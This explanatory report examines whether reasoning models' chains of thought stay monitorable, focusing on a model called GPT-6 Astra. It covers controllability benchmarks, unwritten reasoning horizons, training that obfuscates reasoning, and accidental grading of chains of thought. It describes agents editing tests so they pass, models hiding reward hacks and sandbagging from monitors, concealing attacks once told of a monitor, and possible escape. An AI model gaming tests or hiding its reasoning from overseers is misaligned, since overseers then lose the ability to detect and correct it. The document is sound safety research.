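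The statement rules out the worst interpretation. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100, Astra's could be at most 200, but the loop in the Geiping model raised its depth from 8 to 132. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, called the clarification great news and the increase in opaque serial depth minor. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, wrote that it would be a very dark day for AI if a leading laboratory did a full-scale training run of a recurrent model, or of any other model that people couldn't monitor, but that "this day is not today".

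However, a factor of two is a wide margin, and the statement doesn't give the number of loops or compare Astra with its predecessor, Sol. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model could use the same depth far better. Outsiders also can't check the claim. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, and its measure is meant to make those disclosures comparable.

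Much of the public argument also confused reasoning that OpenAI withholds from customers with reasoning that the model never writes down. Some users believed that Astra's CoT was hidden because of the loops. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questions whether the two are related. OpenAI had withheld raw chains of thought from customers since o1-preview, long before any report of recurrent depth. Its own monitors can still read those chains of thought, which is not possible for reasoning that the model never turned into text.

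The alarm was mostly about what would come next, and the critics have a strong case on that point. Once a company can train a looped model, it can raise the number of loops a little with each generation, and monitoring could fail without any single increase looking like the point of failure. Korbak and colleagues recommended in a 2025 paper that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the paper, and that developers report on such matters to the EU's AI Office under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither the paper's recommendation nor Pachocki's reply set a maximum depth.

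### Harmful tasks that need little or no text

Readers of the estimate disagreed about what Astra could do if its no-CoT horizon really is about half an hour. One argued that even four minutes is plenty of time for a person to wonder about escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to explore the possibility, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long job. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short for a model to do real long-term planning, get past good monitors or copy itself off a company's servers, provided the company is reasonably competent.

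Some harmful acts clearly need so little reasoning that a model can do them without writing any down. The coding agent that changed 90 to 81 in the online shop's test needed a few seconds of thought, as would an agent that claims to have finished a job it gave up on, or one that changes the account number on an invoice. Models could do things like these without written reasoning well before Astra. For such acts, the CoT was useful only because models tended to mention what they were doing.

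It is harder to judge whether Astra could plan longer schemes without writing them down, partly because the half-hour figure is an average over very different tasks. Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics but a little over a minute on chess puzzles. It was about 17 seconds on the Tower of London, a planning test that involves moving balls between pegs in as few moves as possible. One wrong move is enough to fail these puzzles but might not ruin a real scheme. Still, they are the closest tasks in the suite to planning several moves ahead, and they suggest that Astra is much worse at doing this without writing anything down than the average implies.

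On open-ended problems about strategic scheming, however, Astra scored 85% without written reasoning, up from 36% for GPT-5.5. The test had only 97 problems, and a model that does well on a short problem about a scheme may not be able to carry one out. Still, the result gives safety teams less reason to assume that a model needs to write out its reasoning to think strategically.

A 50% success rate may also be the wrong threshold. On the curve behind the 18.7-minute estimate, Astra succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 1.5 minutes. A scheme with five unwritten decisions, each with an 80% chance of being right, would work about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Those odds are poor if any mistake would expose the model, but not if failures look like ordinary errors and the model gets many chances. The same curve gives about a 34% chance of success on a one-hour task,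 although there is little data on tasks that long.

The first reader's fear that a model could get round the limit by spreading a plan over many steps is only partly justified for an ordinary Transformer. Later tokens can draw on the activations from earlier ones, so an unwritten idea isn't lost when the model moves on. But to bring a result from a high layer back to the bottom and build on it there, the model still has to write something down.

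The notes a model relies on need not look suspicious. An agent on a long job writes down file names, error messages and lists of what it has tried, and much of that would be as useful for a harmful plan as for the assigned work. It can also leave results in the files it edits and read them again later. The no-CoT horizon measures what a model can do with no notes at all. Since a real agent always has some, the horizon doesn't set a firm upper limit on what an agent could do without writing down anything incriminating.

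A model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is not written down, but they are weaker evidence. In one of the sabotage-detection tests in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra was the monitor and had to answer immediately. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 99% of the sabotage when it saw both the chain of thought and the actions, and 54% when it saw only the actions. The lower figure is the relevant one for a scheme short enough to leave no trace in the chain of thought, although a monitor that had time to reason would probably do better on the actions alone.

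## Whether models can control what they write while reasoning

A model that has to plan a long harmful task will probably have to write some of the plan down, but a monitor can catch the plan only if the text reveals it. Researchers therefore measure chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning. They might ask it to reason through a physics problem using only lowercase letters, or without using the word "uncertainty", and count how many of its chains of thought comply.

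Testing whether a model can reason in lowercase letters is a proxy for something much harder to measure, which is whether a model with a harmful aim could keep it out of its reasoning text. A model that can't leave out a single word on request probably can't leave out a plan either, so a low score is reassuring. A high score removes that reassurance, though it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

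### The March 2026 benchmark

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced the CoT-Control benchmark in March 2026. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an established test in a subject such as graduate-level science or programming with one instruction about the chain of thought. None of the 13 reasoning models that OpenAI tested could follow these instructions reliably, and the leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) point out in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that models easily follow the same kind of instruction in their final answers.

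The models hadn't misunderstood the task. They often wrote in the CoT that they were breaking the instruction, and then went on breaking it.

In two families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, though the gain tapered off at the largest sizes. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both reduced control. The control score of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, fell more than tenfold over a training run on mathematics. These trends make future levels of control hard to predict, because developers build larger models but also train them more and let them reason for longer.

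OpenAI also told models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them, which raised their scores slightly. It concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, it began reporting controllability in its system cards as an early warning.

### A small amount of training

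The low scores were fairly easy to raise. In April 2026 METR published experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian on four open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Each model got extra training on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions from another benchmark. Their average score on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The two benchmarks have one very similar instruction, to write in capitals, but leaving it out reduced the gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points.

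Training on 240 examples probably didn't teach the models a new skill. Nishimura-Gasparian suggests the ability was already there and the training brought it out. A leading developer probably wouldn't train a model for this on purpose, but a small change in ordinary training might have the same effect by accident. OpenAI's models had already risen from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI seemed unsure why.

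The fine-tuned models still failed to follow instructions more than nine times out of ten, and when they did follow one, they sometimes did little actual reasoning. One fine-tuned model, asked to put "meow" between its words, did so but wrote nothing coherent. METR had not tested whether the extra control made the models harder to monitor.

Nishimura-Gasparian also points out that a model that fails to control its reasoning when a prompt tells it to might still be able to when it has its own motive. A low score on the test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

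### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

Six months after the reassuring results, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than OpenAI's earlier models. Short CoTs are easier to control, and Astra's tend to be short, so OpenAI again compared CoTs of similar length. In CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied with the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March scores cover CoTs of all lengths, so GPT-5.5's 1.7% doesn't mean that it had less control than GPT-5.2.

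A simple calculation shows why length matters so much. Suppose an instruction applies to every sentence, and the model has the same chance s of breaking it in each one. The chance that it gets through n sentences without a slip is:

compliance = (1 − s)ⁿ

A CoT of 1,000 tokens has roughly 50 sentences. With n = 50, the three scores correspond to these error rates:

| Model | Compliance at about 1,000 tokens | Implied rate of slips |
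|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 1 in 13 sentences |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 1 in 28 sentences |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1 in 100 sentences |

By this estimate, Astra makes about a quarter as many slips as Sol, which is a large improvement but a smaller one than the scores suggest. Astra would comply less than 1% of the time in a CoT ten times as long. These figures are rough because they assume that slips are independent, and real slips aren't. OpenAI reports that Astra can also follow complicated instructions in some very long CoTs.

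In one example, the models were told to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a problem about particles. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought on how, or whether, to obey, and broke the rule. Sol wrote less and eventually switched to mostly mathematical symbols, but never complied either. Astra followed the instruction from the first letter. All three got the right answer.

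UK AISI used a different set-up from OpenAI's and also found a large increase from Sol to Astra. Sol followed the instruction in 48% of samples and Astra in 93%, though Astra's control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

Astra may not be the model with the most control. Cheng (2026) reported in October, in a series of short LessWrong posts titled *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models and that even weaker Gemini models generally had more control than OpenAI's. Nobody noticed when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. If Cheng is right, a model with strong control was already in use when OpenAI published its reassuring results in March, and those results were reassuring partly because of which models OpenAI had tested.

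### What increases control

In its November 2026 study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. The first finding appears to contradict the March result, in which more reinforcement learning reduced OLMo's score by a factor of ten.

Both findings can be true. OLMo was a small model that practised only mathematics, and that training didn't reward it for following instructions about its CoT. A leading model's training covers many more kinds of task, including some that reward careful instruction-following, and that behaviour may carry over to its reasoning. Model-generated data could also have much the same effect as METR's 240 examples if some of it contains reasoning in a deliberately controlled style. These explanations are plausible, but the contrast between the two findings doesn't establish either. It does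 show that developers can't count on further reinforcement learning to keep controllability low.

Both kinds of training are standard, and developers use them for reasons unrelated to controlling the CoT. As with lower perplexity and unwritten reasoning, a developer trying only to build a better model may weaken monitoring. OpenAI also regards controllability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, so how much monitoring weakens depends on how closely control and concealment are related.

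### Changing the style and leaving things out

A model's ability to leave information out of its reasoning is more relevant to monitoring than its ability to write in capitals, and the two seem to be separate. If the shop's coding agent wrote "I WILL CHANGE 90 TO 81 IN THE TEST", a monitor would still easily spot the tampering.

Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models on eight instructions. Six were to add something or change the style, for example by numbering each sentence or writing in Spanish, and two were to leave out either a particular word or all first-person expressions. They then calculated how similarly the models ranked on each pair of instructions, from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). The six addition and style instructions had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another, and the two omission instructions had a correlation of 0.74. The average between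 the two groups was −0.29, so models that were better at adding things or changing their style were, if anything, slightly worse at leaving things out.

In a test where a monitor had to work out which physics theorems a model had used, models that were better at adding and restyling text were easier to monitor (correlations between 0.29 and 0.74), while models that were better at avoiding the first person or a given word were harder to monitor (−0.37 and −0.55). This pattern was weak or mixed in most of the other tests, and in Scruples, the test about moral judgements, every kind of control was correlated with being easier to monitor. These correlations are only suggestive because they come from twelve models and noisy scores, many of them bunched near the top or bottom of the scale.

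The average score over all instructions can therefore rise without any change in the ability that matters for concealment. That doesn't seem to have happened with Astra, because OpenAI found that its score rose for all eight types of instruction in the benchmark.

Leaving out a word is much easier than leaving out a fact. When Nishimura-Gasparian asked models to solve a problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without writing "uncertainty", they avoided the word by not naming the principle. A physicist would probably still recognise it from the calculation. Similarly, the shop's agent could avoid the word "test" and still write that it was replacing 90 with 81. To conceal the tampering, the agent would have to notice and leave out everything that might reveal it, while still doing whatever reasoning it needed.

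Haskins and colleagues, cited by Van Deventer and colleagues, tested the link more directly. They trained models on documents about monitoring and found that those with more controllable CoTs were more likely to obscure their reasoning afterwards. Control over letter case didn't predict this, but several other kinds of control did.

The benchmark can also make control look weaker than it is. Van Deventer and colleagues found that models often failed at the first word because they began with a stock phrase, such as "Okay", that broke the instruction. Helping two of the models past this obstacle, without retraining, raised their average compliance by 34 and 41 percentage points, with the gains mainly in style and addition. A model that wanted to mislead a monitor could still begin with "Okay", so this difficulty would do little to stop it. Some of the low scores in March may reflect the difficulty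 of starting in an unusual way rather than a lack of control over the rest of the text.

### Hiding short and long reasoning

OpenAI also tested concealment directly by telling models to misbehave without getting caught. When Astra deliberately got questions wrong, a monitor that read only the CoT caught fewer than 11% of these errors, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. For this behaviour, more control went with more successful concealment.

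Getting a multiple-choice question wrong takes little reasoning, though, so Astra had little reasoning to hide. The same is true of one of the more striking examples in the system card, in which OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else in its CoT. Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. It could presumably recall the answer without writing anything down, so writing about something else didn't make the question harder.

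To test tasks that need long reasoning, OpenAI gave the models mathematics problems to solve secretly while they worked on a programming job. It chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that Astra would need its CoT. Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw the full record always detected the extra work. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning in unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to harmful tasks that a model can do without a CoT.

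This is the best evidence that control over the text has not yet become a general ability to conceal reasoning, but the test favoured the monitor. OpenAI had told it to look for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming job. A plan to misuse a company's servers would use many of the same words as ordinary work on those servers, and a monitor in real use may not be told what kind of plan to look for.

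Tests of whether a model would use its control without being told to have had mixed results so far. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor was reading its CoT, but didn't ask it to hide anything. The monitor caught substantially fewer of the attacks than when OpenAI hadn't mentioned the monitor, although a monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught them all. In the test with deliberately wrong answers, mentioning the monitor made little difference. Astra was following an instruction to misbehave in both tests, so neither shows how often it would conceal misbehaviour of its own.

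Astra's control over what it writes could also distort the measurements that developers rely on. On the impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI asked the model to be less monitorable than when it asked for more monitorability. Asking for more monitorability didn't help the monitor catch more than usual. Sol's results were about the same whatever OpenAI asked for. A developer testing a model like Astra therefore has to consider whether the model is writing as openly as it would in ordinary use.

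## How training changes the written reasoning

Training a reasoning model to solve problems also changes its chain of thought (CoT). The effect is most direct when a grader reads the CoT and the grader's score affects the reward. But the CoT can also change when a software error reveals text the developer meant to hide from the grader, when the grader reads only the final output, or even when software checks only the result.

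### Penalising bad thoughts

If a monitor can catch cheating during training, an obvious next step is to cut the reward whenever it does. OpenAI published a test of this idea in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model during its training. GPT-4o caught 95% of two widespread kinds of cheating when it saw the model's chain of thought and actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions.

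They then trained a less advanced agent to fix small programs that failed some of their tests. The agent could edit the tests, although the researchers had instructed it not to. They counted a run as cheating if every test passed but at least one failed after they undid the agent's changes to the tests.

When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the agent soon learned to edit them. Its chain of thought (CoT) openly described this, and by halfway through training a GPT-4o monitor that read only the CoT caught nearly every case. A second agent was rewarded only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. It wrote more honest solutions and cheated less than the first agent, but it still cheated at a significant rate. Its CoTs came to read like ordinary repair plans, and the monitor's recall fell to almost zero.

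Baker and colleagues also tried the monitor as a filter, letting each agent make up to 32 attempts until the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor also did better on this test, producing more honest solutions than the ordinary agent without cheating more often. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly. The rate stayed low for the ordinary agent, though midway through training that agent often had none of its 32 attempts accepted.

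A developer could in principle stop training at the quarter mark and keep the benefit, but it would need a measure of cheating that doesn't rely on the monitor. Baker and colleagues had one because they built tasks in which cheating was easy to detect. In most training the developer has only the monitor, which would show the cheating disappearing. The experiment favoured concealment, since the cheats were simple and the monitor couldn't see the edits. An agent might still have to reason in writing about a more complex cheat. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also found, with a 7-billion-parameter model, that later training can partly undo the damage.

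Google has seen a milder version of the same effect. In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the CoT. The share of reward hacks not mentioned in the text rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words in the CoT became 61% less common. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

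If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. On this estimate, the pressure quadrupled the silent hacks, while the number that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most hacks still left some trace in the CoT, unlike in OpenAI's experiment, but a longer run might have changed that.

### When a reward damages the text

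Not every reward for the CoT has this effect, and in 2026 researchers proposed a way to predict before training which ones will. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the output and a part that depends only on the text of the CoT. The output reward shapes the model's computation, because the model has to do whatever computation leads to a good output, while the CoT reward shapes only the text. The two conflict if no text can both earn a high CoT reward and truthfully describe the computation that earns a high output reward.

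As an example of a conflict, suppose the online shop's coding agent earns 1 point if the tests pass and loses 0.5 if a monitor finds a plan in its CoT to tamper with the tests. An honest repair works 60% of the time. All these numbers are invented.

| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.6 | 0.6 |
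| Edits the test and writes about it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Edits the test and doesn't write about it | 1 | 1 |

At first the agent almost always writes about what it is going to do, so training has few silent edits to reinforce. The penalty makes an open edit earn less reward than an honest repair, so the agent cheats less. Once silent edits start to appear by chance, they earn the most reward, and training makes them more common. This would explain why the penalty in Baker and colleagues' experiment helped at first.

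If a bonus of 0.2 for writing the CoT in capitals replaces the penalty, an honest repair is worth 0.8, and an edited test is worth 1.2 whether or not the agent writes about the edit. The agent will still learn to cheat, but it gains nothing by leaving the plan out of its CoT, so a monitor can read the plan there in capitals. The researchers call such a pair of rewards orthogonal.

In an aligned pair of rewards, text that earns the CoT reward also helps the model get the output right. Suppose a model earns 1 point for the correct product of 8,734 and 6,892, plus 0.1 for each correct partial product in its CoT. If it guesses immediately and is right 5% of the time, it earns 0.05 on average. If it writes all four partial products correctly and then adds them correctly 90% of the time, it earns an average of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so the reward favours text that the model uses to reach its answer.

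The researchers tested their predictions on two tasks, hiding a backdoor in a program and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on, which may be why some earlier experiments found no concealment despite an incentive for it.

The same kind of reward can fall into different categories on different tasks. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that made it ambiguous what the model was tracking. Yet Lewis-Lim and colleagues had cut chains of thought by about 70% with little loss of monitorability, presumably because their training removed mostly words that the monitor didn't need.

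It is hard for a developer to predict what the output reward will favour. The penalty on the shop's agent conflicts with the output reward only because editing the test earns a higher reward. Developers would fix the tests if they knew this, but they could easily miss it and assume the penalty is harmless. The prediction also gives only the direction of the effect, not how much training a model can undergo before its CoT becomes misleading.

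### Grading only the output

Hiding the chain of thought from graders does not fully prevent these problems, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, which describes two ways in which pressure on the output also affects the reasoning.

First, as Korbak and colleagues had warned, a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too, because the same parameters produce both.

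Training can change a model's chain of thought (CoT) even if the grader never reads it. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the CoT affects how safe the output looks, and training reinforces the two together. Suppose an agent earns 1 point after editing the test, and a grader takes off 0.5 if the closing message admits the edit. If the agent wrote about the edit in its CoT, it admits it 60% of the time; otherwise, it admits it 10% of the time. Responses whose CoT mentions the edit then earn 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, while those whose CoT leaves it out earn 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so training favours leaving it out.

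The researchers found spillover in small models on three tasks. In one, a model with 8 billion parameters had to submit an answer by running a script, and it could reliably find the answer only by reading the script's code. The researchers penalised outputs that mentioned reading the code. The model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, so it must still have been reading the code, but its CoT mentioned this less often. In another task, a smaller model could score well only by using a hint. After a similar penalty, it kept using the hint but mentioned it much less.

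In the third task, the model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalized for writing out the expanded derivative in its output. The expanded derivative disappeared from its chain of thought as well. A reader objected that the model had nothing to conceal, because it had stopped doing what the penalty targeted. The researchers agreed that the result shows a change in reasoning rather than concealment.

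They also tested two remedies. One uses separate models for the CoT and the output, so that grading the output doesn't change the parameters that write the reasoning. The other removes from each training update the part that reinforces a CoT for leading to a safe-looking output. Using both eliminated the spillover in the script task and most of it in the polynomial task, with little or no loss of reward. In the hint task, using both preserved the monitor's view, but the model earned almost no reward. Either remedy alone also preserved the monitor's view, with some loss of performance.

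In all three tasks, the model could succeed without writing the missing text. Spillover therefore mainly threatens what models mention out of habit, and doesn't undermine the argument that long reasoning has to appear in the text. Spillover is still a problem for developers that have to grade an agent's messages because, Pachocki reports, these are now mixed in with the reasoning.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

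Developers have also graded CoTs without meaning to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three incidents. A technical error gave the reward function access to the CoT in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's CoTs, mostly near the end of its training. Graders also had access to Opus 4's CoTs, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

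Redwood Research argues that someone checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the largest error. If that error affected 8% of episodes at random, the chance of missing it would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, so someone doing the same check would have missed it about 99% of the time. A more sensitive test is to change only the CoT in a record and see whether the score changes. Anthropic didn't rely much on CoT monitoring in its risk report, so keeping graders away from the CoT was not among its top priorities.

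Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake of grading its models' chains of thought (CoTs) during training. OpenAI then built a system to detect CoT grading, ran it on past training runs, and found that some of its graders had seen the CoTs of recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' chains of thought (CoT) during training was unlikely to have done substantial harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the two main pieces of evidence. OpenAI found no clear difference between the scores given by graders that could see the CoT and those given by graders that couldn't. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4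 Instant as well and found no effect on its score, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research found this mostly convincing and estimated that it removed 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too narrow for these tests to detect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts overall, and the grader marked down only those. The average scores would barely change, but the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish, and safety researchers would lose the evidence they most want. Guan and colleagues had already found that a model penalised for mentioning only a few topics kept almost the same monitorability score.

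Such small fractions can still involve a lot of training. In a run of ten trillion tokens, a figure Redwood Research uses only for illustration, 1.5% is 150 billion tokens. If seeing the CoT changed 1% of the scores, 1.5 billion tokens would have been under pressure, possibly more than in nearly all published experiments on the subject. In OpenAI's own experiments, almost all of which had more affected samples than any of the released models, the CoT properties it examined did not change. Redwood Research replies that rare remarks about misaligned aims may respond to training faster or slower than the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the CoT sounds.

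The idea of conflicting rewards suggests why most accidental grading could be harmless. A grader that scores the quality of an answer is unlikely to mark down a CoT unless the CoT mentions something bad, which is rare. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking or other worrying aims. Even if it did, Redwood expects the CoT would probably still reveal a plan for a damaging action.

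Redwood Research writes that the evidence for these judgements would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively. It also suspects that the accidents matter less than other influences, such as spillover and training new models on text from older ones, which can pass on an altered way of reasoning. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because they don't clearly separate thinking from output during training, so grading one affects the other.

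### Text that becomes hard to follow

Even if a developer grades only the final answer, training could produce a CoT that people can't read. Training of this kind made DeepSeek-R1-Zero switch between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. A penalty for mixing languages made the text easier to read but lowered performance. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR found fragments in the reasoning such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions".

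Jose (2025), cited by Sullivan and Koller (2026) in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that leading reasoning models sometimes write unintelligible passages in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning. Removing these passages lowered performance considerably, which suggests that the models were using them.

Sullivan and Koller set out to show when this drift can happen. They measure it by comparing a model with an ideal distribution P, which gives the probability that a person would write a particular chain of reasoning and answer in response to a prompt x:

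drift(π) = average over prompts x of Σ P(z, y | x) × ln [ P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ]

Here z is the reasoning, y is the answer, and π is the model's probability for the pair. The drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do and grows as the model becomes less likely to write what a person would.

One theorem shows that training on results alone puts no upper limit on how far the written reasoning can drift, since the reward doesn't depend on it. A second shows that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, does limit drift, because the examples keep pulling the model back towards a fixed style. A third, the most worrying for monitoring, shows that for any cap on drift, a model with a looser cap could earn a higher reward.

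That result is weaker than it sounds, because the measure covers answers as well as reasoning, so drift can rise even when the reasoning stays the same. Suppose people and a model all write the same plain reasoning for a problem, and people then give the right answer 90% of the time. The model's drift is 0 if it is also right 90% of the time, about 0.37 if it is right 99.9% of the time, and about 1.06 if it is right 99.9999% of the time. The drift has no upper limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

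Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts. On a problem that people usually get wrong, human reasoning leads to a wrong answer, so if a model writes the same reasoning and then gives the right answer, the words no longer mean what they used to. This is a reasonable point about very hard problems, but it doesn't imply that the text has to become unreadable. The theorem also doesn't show how much reward a developer would lose by keeping the text readable, which the developer would need to know.

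Their experiments address the narrower question of when drift appears. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, by reinforcement learning and by imitation, with five runs of each. Other small models then read parts of each chain of thought, without seeing the question, and guessed which answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the readers did worse after reinforcement learning than after imitation. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

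Sullivan and Koller propose that drift accompanies new skills. Before training, Qwen already produced a correct answer about 61% of the time, but it often kept writing and spoiled its final submission. Much of its rise to 79% came from learning to stop once it had answered. Llama rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, so both had to learn something they could hardly do before. Leading developers mostly want to train models on problems that are new to the models, so this would be bad for monitoring if the explanation holds at those developers' scale.

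But the evidence for it comes from one exception among three small models on one set of problems, and the drift was much milder than in the GPT-5 fragments. The comparison also favored imitation, because those models had learned from reasoning that people wrote. OpenAI's two much larger training runs had shown no lasting decline in monitorability, and UK AISI could still generally follow Astra's reasoning.

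### Early gains in monitorability

Training on results can also make a model's chain of thought more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports this effect in two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, trained on problems whose answers software could check. A monitor became better at telling whether hints had influenced the models' answers, and most of the improvement came in the first 300 of 800 training steps. OpenAI's two large runs had shown a similar early rise.

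| Training problems | Largest gain in g-mean², steps 0 to 300 | Further gain, steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The gain in monitorability depended more on the training problems than on how capable the models became. Training the larger model only on science made it considerably less monitorable in programming and in a test for sandbagging. Practice at following precise instructions helped most at first, and it still helped when added after 600 steps of other training. Adding it raised the larger model's best average score from 0.54 to 0.64. The same kind of practice might also give a model more control over its CoT, so a developer could improve one measure while worsening the other.

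The smaller model averaged 0.21 after 400 training steps on mathematics problems it rarely solved, compared with 0.39 after easier ones. The researchers suspect that it found too few right answers for training to give it consistent habits of reasoning. If so, the hard problems mostly failed to improve the CoT rather than damaging it, and the lower score may not support Sullivan and Koller. Sullivan and Koller similarly attribute Gemma's smaller drift to rewards that were too rare to change the model much.

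It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects better reasoning text. The more monitorable versions of the models generally attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and less to the CoT while answering. Such a model may mention a hint more often because it attends more to the prompt, which contains the hint. Its score would then rise even if its answer depended less on the reasoning that a monitor reads.

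## Whether capability itself makes reasoning harder to monitor

People who agree that monitorability is falling disagree about why, so their forecasts differ. If greater capability alone makes models harder to monitor, every developer will face the decline, however carefully it trains its models, but if the cause is particular choices about data, rewards or design, developers can reverse those choices. Most of the argument is about GPT-6 Astra, the clearest case of a decline so far.

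### OpenAI's explanation

When OpenAI released Astra, Korbak, who worked there at the time, attributed the drop in monitorability to "a jump in intelligence" rather than to direct pressure on the chain of thought (CoT) or changes to the architecture. The main evidence was that, across a few generations of OpenAI's models, control over the CoT correlated strongly with no-CoT capability. OpenAI also told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional.

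The correlation has a plausible explanation. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a write-up of OpenAI's March research, reports that models had slightly more control over their CoTs on easy tasks. This is probably because a model can solve an easy task without its CoT, so it can write almost anything there and still get the answer right. As models improve, more tasks become easy in this sense. One model might need 1,000 tokens of working to solve a physics problem that its successor can solve with none. The successor's CoT could then be very short, or entirely in capitals, without affecting the answer.

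If this were the whole explanation, control should have risen mainly on tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Consistent with this, Astra could hide short reasoning from a monitor but not long reasoning. However, it could also follow complicated instructions in some very long CoTs, which fits the explanation less well.

Even in OpenAI's own account, intelligence is only part of why reasoning becomes harder to monitor. One of the causes Pachocki lists, the mixing of reasoning with supervised messages, comes from how the company builds and trains its agents.

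### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains a large part of the decline, but thinks the decline was too big for that to be the only cause. Judging by Astra's general capability, Mowshowitz would have expected a no-CoT time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes on UK AISI's mathematics test, but the institute measured 30.9 minutes. Epoch AI's index also supports this view, because Astra's overall capability score was on trend even though its unwritten reasoning improved far more than usual.

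That comparison has weaknesses. Leaked problems may have inflated the horizon, and an index built from many benchmarks could miss a jump in one underlying ability. Astra also looks less unusual when measured by the estimated rate of slips per sentence in controlling the CoT. That rate fell by a factor of about 3.6 from Sol to Astra, after falling by a factor of 2.2 from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Progress still accelerated on this measure, but much less than it did in the compliance scores.

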